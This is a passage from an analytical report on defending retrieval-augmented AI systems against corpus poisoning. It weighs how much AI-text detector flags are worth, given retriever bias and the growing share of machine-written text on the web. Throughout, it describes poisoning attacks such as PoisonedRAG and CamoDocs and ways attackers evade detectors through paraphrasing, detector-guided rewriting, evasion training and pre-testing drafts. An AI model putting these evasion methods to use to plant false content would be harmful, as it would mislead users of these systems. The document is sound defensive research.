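| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

All four tools searched the same web, so the choice of search system can change the share of machine-written sources almost fourfold. The 25 most-cited domains, including Wikipedia, supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. The rest came from many other sites, most of which the tools cited once or twice.

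Before relying on Pangram, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts they had recent models write, and it made no errors. They then tested it on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material, and it classed 31% of them as human. Some of those articles may have been written by people. If all 105 were machine-written, and Pangram missed the same proportion of the machine-written texts among the cited sources, the true share of such texts would be about 23%.

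In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined the summaries that Google places above its search results for queries on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" subjects, such as health and finance. The summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human ones, even when the documents had the same search rank. The difference came mainly from cited pages that were not among the retrieved results. An operator who measures the machine-written share of a search engine's results may therefore underestimate the share among the final answer's sources.

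### Do retrievers favour machine-written text?

A retriever may return a high share of machine-written passages because it tends to rank them above human-written ones. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits Dai and colleagues with discovering this tendency, called source bias. It attributes the bias to low perplexity: models write predictable text, and neural retrievers score predictable text higher than its content deserves.

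The usual test has a language model rewrite each passage in a human-written collection without changing its meaning. Researchers then put both versions in the same corpus, run searches and see which version ranks higher. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) repeated the original experiment with passages rewritten by Llama 2 and confirmed the result for four retrievers. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims and the abstracts that bear on them, the retriever ANCE put a relevant machine-written passage first in 24.7% of searches and a relevant human-written one first in 15.3%.

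But the retrievers in that experiment had all learned from MS MARCO, whose training examples pair real search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested versions of several retrievers from before that stage of training. The figures for one of them, Contriever, show the preference reversing:

| Contriever | Test set | Relevant human passage first | Relevant machine-written passage first |
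|---|---|---|---|
| Before MS MARCO training | SciFact | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| After MS MARCO training | SciFact | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| Before MS MARCO training | Natural Questions | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| After MS MARCO training | Natural Questions | 25.9% | 32.5% |

Other retrievers had no consistent preference before this training. An early version of E5 strongly favoured machine-written passages on SciFact and human-written ones on Natural Questions. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity using the retrievers' own internal representations, and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance. This weakens the claim that predictability explains the bias.

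*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written passages on every collection, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Results varied among general-purpose embedding models, which many RAG systems use. GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 of the 14 collections, while BCE favoured human-written text on 12.

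They attribute this preference to the relevance labels used in training. The MS MARCO passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection and to use slightly more specific words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to score passages higher for these qualities will also favor machine-written text. The preference remained when the researchers lengthened the machine-written passages, which had often been shorter than the human ones. Perplexity alone can account for little of it, however, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was never stronger than −0.033.

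Retrievers' preference for machine-written text is often small. Huang, Bi and colleagues measure it as the human-written share of the top five results minus the machine-written share, with higher places weighted more. On Natural Questions, the five label-trained retrievers scored between −0.042 and −0.099. A score of −0.1 means that machine-written passages take 55% of the weighted places when the corpus contains equal numbers of both versions. If that advantage carried over to a corpus in which 24% of legitimate passages are machine-written, about 28% of the legitimate passages retrieved would be machine-written. For an operator, the retriever's preference therefore matters less than how much of the corpus is machine-written. The preference also favors poisoned and legitimate machine-written passages equally, so it doesn't help a detector tell them apart.

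### The most a flag can be worth

Dividing the two flag rates from the first section gives

likelihood ratio = [*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*] / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

where, as before, *a* and *b* are the machine-written shares of poisoned and legitimate passages, and the detector works equally well on both groups.

Improving the detector cannot raise the ratio above 1/*b*. For any detector that does no worse than guessing, *d* is at least as large as *f*. The numerator is a weighted average of *d* and *f*, so it is at most *d*. The denominator is at least *bd*, because its other term cannot be negative. The ratio is therefore at most *d*/(*bd*), which is 1/*b*. If a quarter of legitimate passages are machine-written, a flag can at most quadruple the odds that a passage is poisoned.

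The next table assumes that attackers always use a language model (*a* = 1), that the detector catches 95% of machine-written passages, and that it wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The table also treats some of the page-level estimates above as passage-level estimates.

| Machine-written share of legitimate passages | Where such a share might occur | Legitimate passages flagged | Likelihood ratio | Ceiling |
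|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | An archive with almost no recent text | 1.9% | 49 | 100 |
| 5.8% | .gov pages | 6.5% | 15 | 17 |
| 11.6% | The most central domains | 11.9% | 8 | 8.6 |
| 24% | The crawled web as a whole | 23.6% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 32.8% | English-only web pages | 31.8% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the archive with almost no recent text, replacing this detector with a perfect one would roughly double the value of a flag, from a ratio of 49 to 100. On the crawled web, it would raise the ratio only from 4.0 to 4.2. Even a much weaker detector, with a detection rate of 72% and a false positive rate of 4.5%, would reach 3.5 there. An operator with a web corpus therefore gains little from a better detector, at least for this purpose. A perfect detector's ratio is also falling as the machine-written share of the web grows. If that share grew by 8.1 points for another year, it would reach 32%, and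 the ratio would drop to about 3.1.

These figures overstate how well the method works if some attackers write their own text or copy other people's. The ratio on the crawled web would be 2.0 if a model wrote only half of the poisoned passages, and exactly 1 if a model wrote 24% of them, the same share as among legitimate passages. Below that share, a flagged passage is less likely to be poisoned than an unflagged one. This could happen in a corpus of model-written marketing pages if the attacker plants stock sentences like those in the templated version of CorruptRAG.

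An operator can estimate the upper limit on the likelihood ratio for a particular corpus without knowing *b*. The limit is 1 divided by the detector's flag rate on legitimate passages, because a detector can flag at most 100% of the poisoned ones. Poisoned passages are so rare in most corpora that this rate is almost the same as the flag rate over the whole collection, which the operator can measure. If a detector flags 20% of a random sample from a company's files, a flag can multiply the odds of poisoning by at most about five.

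### A corpus of a million passages

Imagine a corpus of a million web passages in which an attacker has planted 100, all of them written by a model. Of the 999,900 legitimate passages, 24% are machine-written. With the same detection rate of 95% and false positive rate of 1%, the results would be:

| Passages | Number | Flagged | Flagged by a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 95 | 100 |
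| Legitimate, machine-written | 239,976 | 227,977 | 239,976 |
| Legitimate, human-written | 759,924 | 7,599 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 235,671 | 240,076 |

About one flagged passage in 2,500 is poisoned, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole corpus, which is the fourfold increase given by the formula. A reviewer who checked 200 flagged passages a day would need more than three years to check them all and would find a poisoned one about every 12 days.

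Switching to the perfect detector removes all 7,599 false alarms on human-written text and catches the five remaining poisoned passages. But it also flags 11,999 more legitimate machine-written passages, so total false alarms rise by 4,400.

Deleting everything that the ordinary detector flags would remove 95% of the poisoned passages and nearly a quarter of the legitimate corpus. If the attacker had typed the 100 poisoned passages by hand, the same deletion would remove only about one of them. The poisoned share of the corpus would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 7,700, because the filter would have removed so much legitimate text.

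Checking passages only after retrieval leaves the corpus intact, but false alarms remain frequent. If the detector flags 16% of legitimate passages, the rate that Allaham and Diakopoulos found among cited sources, and a system retrieves five legitimate passages, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%, assuming flags are independent. At the imagined corpus's 23.6% flag rate, the chance is 74%. A system that withheld an answer whenever the detector flagged a retrieved passage would therefore block most questions that nobody had attacked.

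Real search results are not quite independent, because some subjects attract more machine-written pages than others. The Bing results give a rough measure of this effect. For 43.8% of queries, the first ten results included at least one mostly machine-written site. If the second ten had been independent of the first and equally likely to include such a site, the share would have risen to 68% across all twenty results. He and Govindan found 63.5%, so clustering reduced the number of affected queries only slightly.

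## Paraphrasing, human editing and mixed authorship

The likelihood ratios so far depend on the assumption that a detector works equally well on poisoned and legitimate passages. This is reasonable only if attackers plant model-written text unchanged. An attacker who knows about the filter can have a second model reword the text, pay a person to edit it, or start from something a person wrote. The argument's fourth premise is that attackers cannot do any of this without considerable money or effort.

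### Automatic paraphrasing

Paraphrasing is the simplest way to disguise machine-written text, and researchers tested it within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a model called DIPPER to reword whole paragraphs. Its training data were pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels. They ran 300-token passages from GPT-2 XL through DIPPER once and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human text. At DIPPER's strongest setting, DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 70.3% to 4.6%, GPTZero's from 13.9% to 1.2%, and a watermark detector's from 100% to 57.2%. By the researchers' automatic measure of similarity, 94% of the passages kept their meaning.

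Most of those detectors were weak even on text that hadn't been paraphrased. DetectGPT detected none of the original GPT-3.5 text at that threshold, and OpenAI's own classifier detected 30% of it before paraphrasing and 15.6% after.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a small model reworded GPT-2 text one sentence at a time. DetectGPT's AUROC dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. OpenAI's trained RoBERTa classifier lost less, still catching about 92% of the texts at a 1% false positive rate, down from 100%. When the attacker could make ten versions of each text and keep the one with the lowest score, the classifier caught 80%.

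Later tests confirm that rewording alone doesn't always help the attacker. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) had a small Qwen model reword 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections. After a light rewrite, every detector's AUROC was at least as high as before, apparently because the second model added stylistic patterns of its own. A second, heavier rewrite, which removed numbered lists and formal transitions and added conversational imperfections, cut the detection rate of a trained DistilBERT classifier from 99.5% to 67.5%. Many of the rewritten texts scored close to the classifier's threshold of 0.5 rather than among the human texts, so lowering the threshold would catch some of them but also produce more false positives.

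Rewording evades detection better when a detector guides it. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), which examines commercial "humanizers" (tools sold for making machine text pass as human), reports that plain paraphrasing can make text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag, while detector-guided paraphrasing evades even detectors built to resist it. It also cites research in which commercial detectors classified the output of base models, which have not been trained as chatbots, as human writing. An attacker with an open base model may therefore not need to reword the text.

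Detectors differ widely in how well they withstand small wording changes. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) altered individual words in three ways and measured how much each detector's performance score fell. Binoculars lost between 27% and 41% of its score, Fast-DetectGPT between 62% and 66%, and average log-likelihood at least 97%.

The best detectors do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), five experienced readers voted on 300 articles, some of them paraphrased or humanized, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Pangram did about as well. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) includes a political science paper that both Pangram and GPTZero scored at 1.0 before humanizing and 0.0 afterwards. A program picked that paper because its scores fell the most, so it shows that a text can escape detection completely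 but not that this is common. But an attacker can select in the same way, by making many versions of a document and planting only one that escapes.

### Training a model to escape detection

An attacker can train a model to evade detectors instead of disguising each passage it writes. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for text that detectors scored as human. Less than a day of training cut the AUROC of OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector from 84% to 63%. The model's perplexity on ordinary web text, a check on its general command of language, rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. When the researchers allowed a larger rise, the AUROC fell to 30%, which means the detector usually rated human text as more machine-like than the model's. The trained models also evaded detectors not used in training.

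*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained newer models to shift their style, and found that the drop in detector performance depended heavily on the kind of text. Detectors lost about 5 percentage points on average on scientific abstracts, but 35 points on news articles from a Llama model. Text from Gemma, the other model tested, was harder for detectors to recognise but easier for human readers.

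The attacker has to train the model only once, and every later passage benefits. Training would therefore suit an operation like CopyCop better than someone who wants to change the answer to one question.

### Human editing and texts with two authors

Editing by people defeats detectors more reliably than editing by models. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes the results on Beemo, the collection of 6,500 expert-edited texts mentioned earlier. The experts' edits made machine-written text harder to detect, whereas text that a model had edited still didn't pass as human.

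Human editing is also far more expensive. For *Triospect* (2026), five annotators each revised 50 machine-written texts, replacing words, rewriting sentences and reordering paragraphs until more than half of the content had changed. The work cost about $2,000, or $8 a text, compared with a few cents to generate one. At that price, disguising the 10,000 documents in the largest CamoDocs tests would cost $80,000. Disguising five short passages would cost only $40, but an attacker could as easily write that many by hand. Paid editing therefore makes sense only when an attack needs too many documents to write by hand but few enough that editing them is affordable.

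An easier method is to have a model rewrite human text. *Humanized but Still True?* gives results from *ARB* (2026), a benchmark with matched versions of the same source texts. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91–94% of the directly generated texts but only 15–31% of the human texts that a model had rewritten.

Detection depends heavily on how much of a human text the model changes. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) had GPT-4o edit human peer reviews at four levels, from minimum to maximum, and tested two detectors, Anchor and Binoculars. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detectors flagged no more than 2.5% of the reviews at the first three levels. At the fourth, Anchor flagged 60.8% and Binoculars 9.2%. An attacker who changes one date or name in a real article edits less than any of these levels requires. Consistent with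 this, Pan and colleagues' minimally revised articles were the hardest of their fakes for a classifier to detect.

### Detectors that learn from disguised text

Developers can counter disguised machine text by adding examples of it to a detector's training data. *Humanized but Still True?* credits the DAMAGE project with defining humanizers as a category. The project evaluated 19 of these tools and then trained a detector to withstand them. *ARB* reports that classifiers with ordinary training were nearly perfect on original ChatGPT answers, but on a benchmark of translated, summarised and paraphrased versions they lost 12 to 13 points of balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on human and on machine text). If all the new errors were missed machine text, the detection rate fell by about 25 points.

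Duan and colleagues propose a method called REACT that trains an attacker and a detector together. The attacker uses a Llama model to rewrite each training passage, guided by two examples, the passages that a stand-in detector rates most human and most machine-like. The detector then learns to label the rewrite as machine-written, the stand-in learns from the detector's outputs, and the cycle repeats. Three readers rated the attacker's rewrites 3.56 out of 5 for human-likeness on average, close to the 3.73 they gave real human texts.

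They then tested the finished detector, REACT, against word replacement, DIPPER, translation into German and back, and rewriting by DeepSeek V3.2. On average, REACT missed 10% of the machine-written texts it had caught before the attack. For the same network with ordinary training, the figure was 21%, excluding two settings where that network was too inaccurate to judge. On RAID, the most varied collection, the figure for REACT was 23%.

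Training a detector only on weakly disguised texts may make it easier to fool than training it without any disguised texts. With 256 training examples from RAID, 28.5% of texts escaped detection after ordinary training and 20.1% after REACT. A version trained against rewrites from a plain instruction, without the two guiding examples, missed 61.7%.

REACT also did better on new material. After training on one collection, it correctly classified 86.6% of texts from another, while the ordinary classifier managed 52.4%, close to guessing. But an operator needs few false positives, and at a false positive rate of 1%, REACT caught an average of 80.8% of undisguised machine text, and 63% on RAID. Allowing for the 10% that escape when disguised, the 80.8% would fall to about 73%. The true figure is probably lower, because the attack tests used a looser threshold.

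Krishna and colleagues suggest a method that does not rely on style, in which the company running a model stores everything the model generates and anyone can check whether a suspect passage resembles a stored text. Rewording changes the words more than the meaning, so the search can still find many reworded passages. With 15 million stored texts, it found 97.3% of them in one collection and 80.4% in another, at a 1% false positive rate. Sadasivan and colleagues reduced the accuracy of such a search to about 60% by rewording the text five times. The method also requires storing users' conversations, which raises privacy concerns, and it cannot find text that an attacker generated on a private server.

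Some detectors estimate how much a machine edited a text instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The detectors in the peer-review test flagged few edited reviews, but the results suggest that good detectors can still rank reviews by how heavily the model edited them. An operator can use such an estimate to identify a page that a model polished throughout, but it is almost no help with a page on which a model changed only one fact, such as the year a bridge opened. REACT's detector doesn't help there either, because it scores the document as a whole and cannot locate the machine-written part.

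### A limit on all detectors

Researchers have asked whether developers or attackers must eventually win, since both could keep improving indefinitely. Sadasivan and colleagues derive a limit on detection from the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

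The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the detection rate *d* can exceed the false positive rate *f* by at most TV:

*d* ≤ *f* + TV

Averaging the highest permitted *d* over all values of *f* from 0 to 1, and remembering that *d* cannot exceed 1, gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector would catch at most 21% of machine-written texts. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

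Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as language models improve. Nobody can measure TV directly for real text, and their evidence comes from artificial data and from GPT-2 models of different sizes. The first inequality also gives a lower bound on TV. On Jabarian and Imas's Amazon reviews, Pangram's detection rate exceeded its false positive rate by about 99 percentage points, so the TV between those human reviews and the four models' versions must have been at least about 0.99. The unaltered output of 2025 models was therefore still easy to distinguish from human writing, and the limit matters for text that an attacker has deliberately made more human-like.

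One detector's failure doesn't prove that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is small. Pangram detected the recent Wix posts that Binoculars could not reliably distinguish from old web pages, so there was a detectable difference between them.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but reply that it applies to one sample of text. Given *n* independent samples from the same source, a detector can compare the whole collections, and the TV between collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. If the TV for one sample is δ, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

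(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving δ therefore quadruples the amount of text required, but as long as δ is above zero, some amount is enough.

In one of their tests, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. The extra text alone should raise it only to about 81%, assuming the passages are independent and scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, so some of the gain may come from the many additional training examples that pairing creates. Their tests of sequence length are more convincing. The AUROC of existing detectors on news and encyclopedia text rose from around 50% to 90% as the samples grew longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer samples still helped.

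The reply holds under two conditions. First, the samples must add new information, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection needs more samples when they depend on one another. Second, δ must not be zero. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) examines texts in which a model chooses some of the tokens and an editor, who can adapt to the preceding text, chooses the rest. If the editor's share is large enough, the mixture can match a human source exactly, so δ is zero and no amount of text is enough to distinguish the two.

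A simple case shows how large a share that takes. Suppose the editor chooses the token at a given position with probability *s*, and the model chooses it otherwise. The editor can make up the difference between the model's probabilities and a human writer's only if the model's contribution never overshoots, that is, if

(1 − *s*) × model's probability ≤ human probability

for every possible token. If the model would write "crucial" 30% of the time where the human writer would do so 10% of the time, the editor must control at least two-thirds of the choices at that point. The heavier a model's stylistic habits, the more of its text an editor has to replace.

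### Pooling passages from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues' main example is a Twitter account that may belong to a bot. The account has posted many messages, and an investigator knows that they all come from the same account. An attacker who plants one to five short passages gives the operator much less evidence.

Poisoned passages like those in PoisonedRAG have about 60 tokens each. At a false positive rate of 1%, the illustrative detector from the section on detection methods would catch 12% of them if it tested them one at a time. If it could combine five into a single 300-token text, it would catch 61%. If disguising the text halved the average difference between human and machine tokens, these rates would fall to 4% and 15%.

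To combine the right five passages, the operator must know or guess that they share a source. Grouping passages by website works when the site has one owner. He and Govindan combined 15 pages per site this way, and it would also work for CopyCop's sites. But on Wikipedia, a forum or a customer-support system, one address holds writing by thousands of people, and an attacker can use a new account for each passage.

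The operator could instead combine the passages the retriever returns for a question and test them together. If five poisoned passages fill all five places, this groups them without the operator needing to know their source. But if an attacker plants one passage, as in CorruptRAG, and the other four are human-written, only one-fifth of the combined text is machine-written. The illustrative detector would then flag the combined text 3.5% of the time, compared with 12% for the poisoned passage alone.

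So the reply holds for operations that publish in bulk under one name, but the one-sample limit applies to a few short passages from separate accounts.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

A reworded passage must still reach the top of the search results and lead the model to the false answer, the two conditions that Zou and colleagues identified. If rewording often makes a passage fail one of these conditions, a detector helps even when it misses the reworded text, because attackers must plant less effective passages to evade it.

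Some evidence suggests that a passage can still supply the answer to a question after rewording. Sadasivan and colleagues took 200 encyclopedia passages, each with a question, and reworded them up to five times with either DIPPER or a Llama 2 model. Another Llama 2 model answered 97% of the questions correctly from the originals. After five rounds, it answered 95.5% correctly from DIPPER's versions and still 97% from the Llama versions. Human raters, however, judged that only 70% of the DIPPER passages and 83% of the Llama passages preserved the content well. Rewording seems more likely to preserve a single fact than the full meaning of a passage.

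But those passages were true, and the answering model may have been able to answer some of the questions without them. A poisoned passage has to override what the model has learned, so a rewrite that blurs a claim or adds a "reportedly" could weaken the attack more than this test suggests. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) similarly suggests that repeated rewording may defeat a search of stored texts because it changes the text's meaning.

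Sadasivan and colleagues did not plant their passages in a retrieval system, so their test does not show how paraphrasing affects search results. In PoisonedRAG, each passage is retrieved largely because it begins with a copied question. A person wrote that question, so the attacker can keep it and paraphrase only the paragraph that follows. Paraphrasing would do more damage to an attack that depends on particular tokens, such as CamoDocs, because it would replace some of them. The attacker would have to paraphrase the text first and choose the tokens afterwards, which might bring back some of the oddness that the disguise removed. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, machine-written passages displaced human ones from the top 20 results even after repeated rewriting, but none of those passages contained a planted falsehood.

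The experiments described here separately measure some of the ways a disguise can weaken an attack. None of them reports, for a single set of disguised poisoned passages, how many the detector misses, how many the retriever returns and how many answers change. Without all three numbers, nobody can say from this evidence how much a disguise weakens an attack overall.

However, an attacker can test drafts in advance on a private copy of a retriever, an answering model and a detector. Suppose one draft in four escapes the detector and four in five of those still work. The attacker needs five drafts, on average, for each usable passage. Scoring five drafts of 50 words with Pangram 4, at the price mentioned earlier, would cost about 13 cents. An operator can keep the choice of detector secret, but Nicks and colleagues found that evasion carries over to other detectors, which limits how much secrecy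 helps.

### When a flag points the wrong way

Even an imperfect disguise makes an authorship detector useless if it lowers the flag rate for poisoned passages to the rate for legitimate ones. In the imagined corpus of a million web passages, the detector flagged 23.6% of legitimate passages. If disguise cuts the rate for poisoned passages from 95% to 20%, the likelihood ratio is 20/23.6, or 0.85, and a flagged passage is slightly less likely to be poisoned than an average one.

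The next table repeats the calculation for four of the corpora in the last section. Each figure is a likelihood ratio.

| Corpus | Legitimate passages flagged | 95% of poison flagged | 50% flagged | 20% flagged | 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive with almost no recent text | 1.9% | 49 | 26 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Most central web domains | 11.9% | 8.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Crawled web as a whole | 23.6% | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
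| English-only web pages | 31.8% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The same disguise leaves a flag quite informative in an old archive, but on the web it makes a flagged passage less likely to be poisoned than an unflagged one. Deleting every flagged passage from the imagined corpus would remove 20 of the 100 poisoned passages and more than 235,000 legitimate ones, raising the poisoned share from one in 10,000 to about one in 9,600.

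The reversal happens because honest authors mostly have no reason to disguise machine text. A clinic that lets a model draft its page on opening hours publishes the draft unchanged. Detectors can also flag text that people wrote themselves and then asked a model to improve. When *Attacking Only Half the Data* paraphrased human documents, Binoculars flagged 14% of them at a threshold meant to flag 1%, and three versions of Fast-DetectGPT flagged between 7% and 20%. Some publishers with no interest in poisoning disguise machine text, for instance because they fear search engines will rank it lower. If many did so, the flag rate for legitimate passages would fall as well, and the ratio would move back towards 1.

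Whether attackers can lower the flag rate to 20% depends on the detector and the method. Rewriting human text with a model was enough to bring Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT to around that level on *ARB*. Heavy rewording left a trained classifier at 67.5%, which would still give a ratio of almost 3 on the crawled web. Pangram lost hardly anything on the 300 articles. Without examples of disguised poison to measure the flag rate on, an operator using the crawled web cannot tell whether the ratio is above or below 1.

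A detector that recognised attempts to disguise machine-written text would avoid this problem. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* mentions tools that sort texts into four categories, including machine-written text that was later humanized. If honest authors seldom humanize their text, that label would be better evidence of poisoning than a "machine-written" verdict. Its value would depend on how often the tool gives that label to ordinary pages and how many publishers humanize their pages for reasons other than poisoning.

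## Ways to use a weak authorship signal

On the crawled web, a flag from an authorship detector raises the odds that a document is poisoned about fourfold at best, and less if attackers disguise their text. An operator can still use this weak signal if a wrong response to a flag does little harm.

### Four responses to a flag

| Response | If the passage is legitimate | If the passage is poisoned |
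|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Every later question loses it | The passage can do no harm |
| Lower its rank | It still appears when nothing better exists | It also still appears when nothing better exists |
| Check its claims | It stays if the claims hold up | The check stops it if a reliable source covers the claim |
| Send it to a reviewer | A person spends a few minutes on it | The reviewer stops it if they recognise the deception |

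Let *p* be the probability that a flagged passage is poisoned, *M* the cost of missing a poisoned passage, and *R* the cost of removing a legitimate one. Removal is worthwhile only if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

or, put another way, if the odds of poisoning are higher than *R*/*M*.

In the imagined corpus of a million web passages, the odds that a flagged passage was poisoned were about 1 to 2,480. For a public web search, removing a flagged passage is therefore worthwhile only if a miss does at least 2,480 times as much harm as a wrong removal. That might be true for some passages. A false customer-service number can cost a caller a lot of money, while readers would hardly notice the loss of one of forty similar pages about a telephone company. But *R* grows as the removals add up, because deleting everything flagged would also remove many of the similar pages that made each single deletion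 look harmless.

Suppose a hospital has a collection of 5,000 passages of treatment guidance, and a model wrote 1% of them. The same detector flags 1.9% of the legitimate passages, and a flag multiplies the odds that a passage is poisoned by 49. If those odds start at 1 to 9,999, as on the web, a flag raises them to about 1 to 204. *R* is also higher, because the collection may have only one passage about a particular drug, and a missing dose can harm a patient just as a wrong one can. Removing flagged passages is still hard to justify, but there are only about 97 of them, which one person can read in half a day at the rate of 200 a day assumed earlier.

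If a reviewer costs $300 a day, each check costs $1.50. Finding one poisoned passage then costs about $310 in a collection like the hospital's and $3,700 on the web, assuming the reviewer always recognises poison.

A system can lower a flagged passage's rank without a reviewer. If it multiplies the similarity score of each flagged passage by 0.9, one that scored 0.80 drops to 0.72, behind an unflagged passage at 0.75. This works best when many legitimate passages answer the question. It does little about a planted page on an invented subject, such as the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", because no legitimate page competes with it.

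Reviewers can check directly whether claims are true and use the flag only to choose which passages to check first. In January 2026, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* described a large trial of this approach. The organisation, which trains new Wikipedia editors, ran Pangram on 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release, and about half the staff spent a month reviewing them. Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two-thirds contained claims that the cited source did not support. Most of the text that staff later reverted had looked acceptable on a quick reading.

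These were presumably careless mistakes, not poisoning. Wiki Education gives no failure rate for the articles that Pangram did not flag, so we can't tell how much the flags improved on choosing articles at random. Checking does take a lot of time, since the staff spent far longer on the clean-up than the editors had probably spent writing.

### Collections that forbid machine-written text

A flag is most useful where legitimate authors rarely use language models, and a rule against using them can help keep such use rare. Volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia accepted such a rule on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch, as Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The new one forbids using a model to generate or rewrite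 any article content. The German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February, with the support of almost two-thirds of voters, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

The English rule has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, and to suggest changes to their own writing, provided they review the changes. The wording of the second exception soon narrowed. Adair quoted it on 23 March as allowing "refinements", but the text in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), from 27 March, allows only "basic copyedits". Wikipedia's page on large language models has since described the exceptions just as narrowly.

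A detector may flag a translation that the rule allows. Light copyediting, the other exception, should be flagged less often. Wiki Education found that the smallest corrections by the writing assistant Grammarly never triggered the detector Pangram, although text from its more advanced features did.

A ban also lowers *R*. An operator who adopts the same rule loses little by removing an honest machine-written passage, because the rule already excludes it. The main harm is then wrongly flagging human writing, which better detectors do reduce. Even so, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models notes that some people write like a model and requires more than stylistic evidence before editors impose sanctions. Its page on signs of AI writing warns against relying solely on detection tools.

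### Sudden changes in one source

An operator can also compare each contributor's recent flag rate with their past rate. Suppose a detector has flagged 2% of someone's passages over several years and then flags 5 of their next 20. If their underlying rate had not changed and the flags were independent, 5 or more flags would occur in about one in 26,000 batches of 20. For a website with a usual flag rate of 24%, that would happen more than half the time, so it would not suggest a change.

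This comparison is fairer to people whose natural style resembles a model's. If the detector normally flags 10% of a writer's own work by mistake, the writer attracts attention only when that rate changes.

A change can have many innocent causes. The contributor may have started using a model, a website may have installed a new page builder, or the detector's developer may have released an update. When an operator watches many sources, some changes will also occur by chance. Among 100,000 contributors with a 2% rate, about four would produce such a batch by luck. The method also needs a history, so it cannot help with an attacker who opens a new account for each passage. It suits cases where someone takes over an established account and publishes in bulk.

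The type of document can also change the rate. In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education used Pangram to check participants' edits almost as they made them. Pangram raised 1,406 alerts, 314 of them for live articles. Most of the others came from early exercises, and Pangram made mistakes on bibliographies and outlines. Staff switched off the alert emails for those exercises and began removing formatting before each check. Wiki Education's later update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), says the organisation uses alerts to choose text for further attention and does not treat them as proof.

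### Combining a flag with other evidence

When two signals are independent, an operator can multiply their likelihood ratios:

odds after both signals = prior odds × ratio of signal A × ratio of signal B

Suppose the prior odds that a document is poisoned are 1 to 9,999, an authorship flag has a likelihood ratio of 4, and some other warning sign has a likelihood ratio of 50. If a document has both, the odds become 200 to 9,999, a probability of about 2%. The flag alone would give 0.04% and the other sign alone 0.5%. With both signs, removing the document would be worthwhile if missing a poisoned document did more than about 50 times as much harm as removing a clean one.

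The prior probability that a passage is poisoned matters as much as the signals. When Kumar and colleagues tested their BERT poison classifier on pairs of poisoned and correct passages from Natural Questions, about 85% of the passages it flagged were poisoned. But half the passages in that test were poisoned, so a flag raised the odds of poisoning by a factor of only about 5.7. If one passage in 10,000 were poisoned, fewer than one in 1,000 flagged passages would be poisoned.

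Two signs are independent here if, among legitimate passages, those that show one are no more likely than the rest to show the other, and the same holds among poisoned passages. New, obscure websites often break this condition. They look suspect because they have few links, no reputation and no history, and they are also more often machine-written, judging by Visokay and colleagues' figures for the least central domains.

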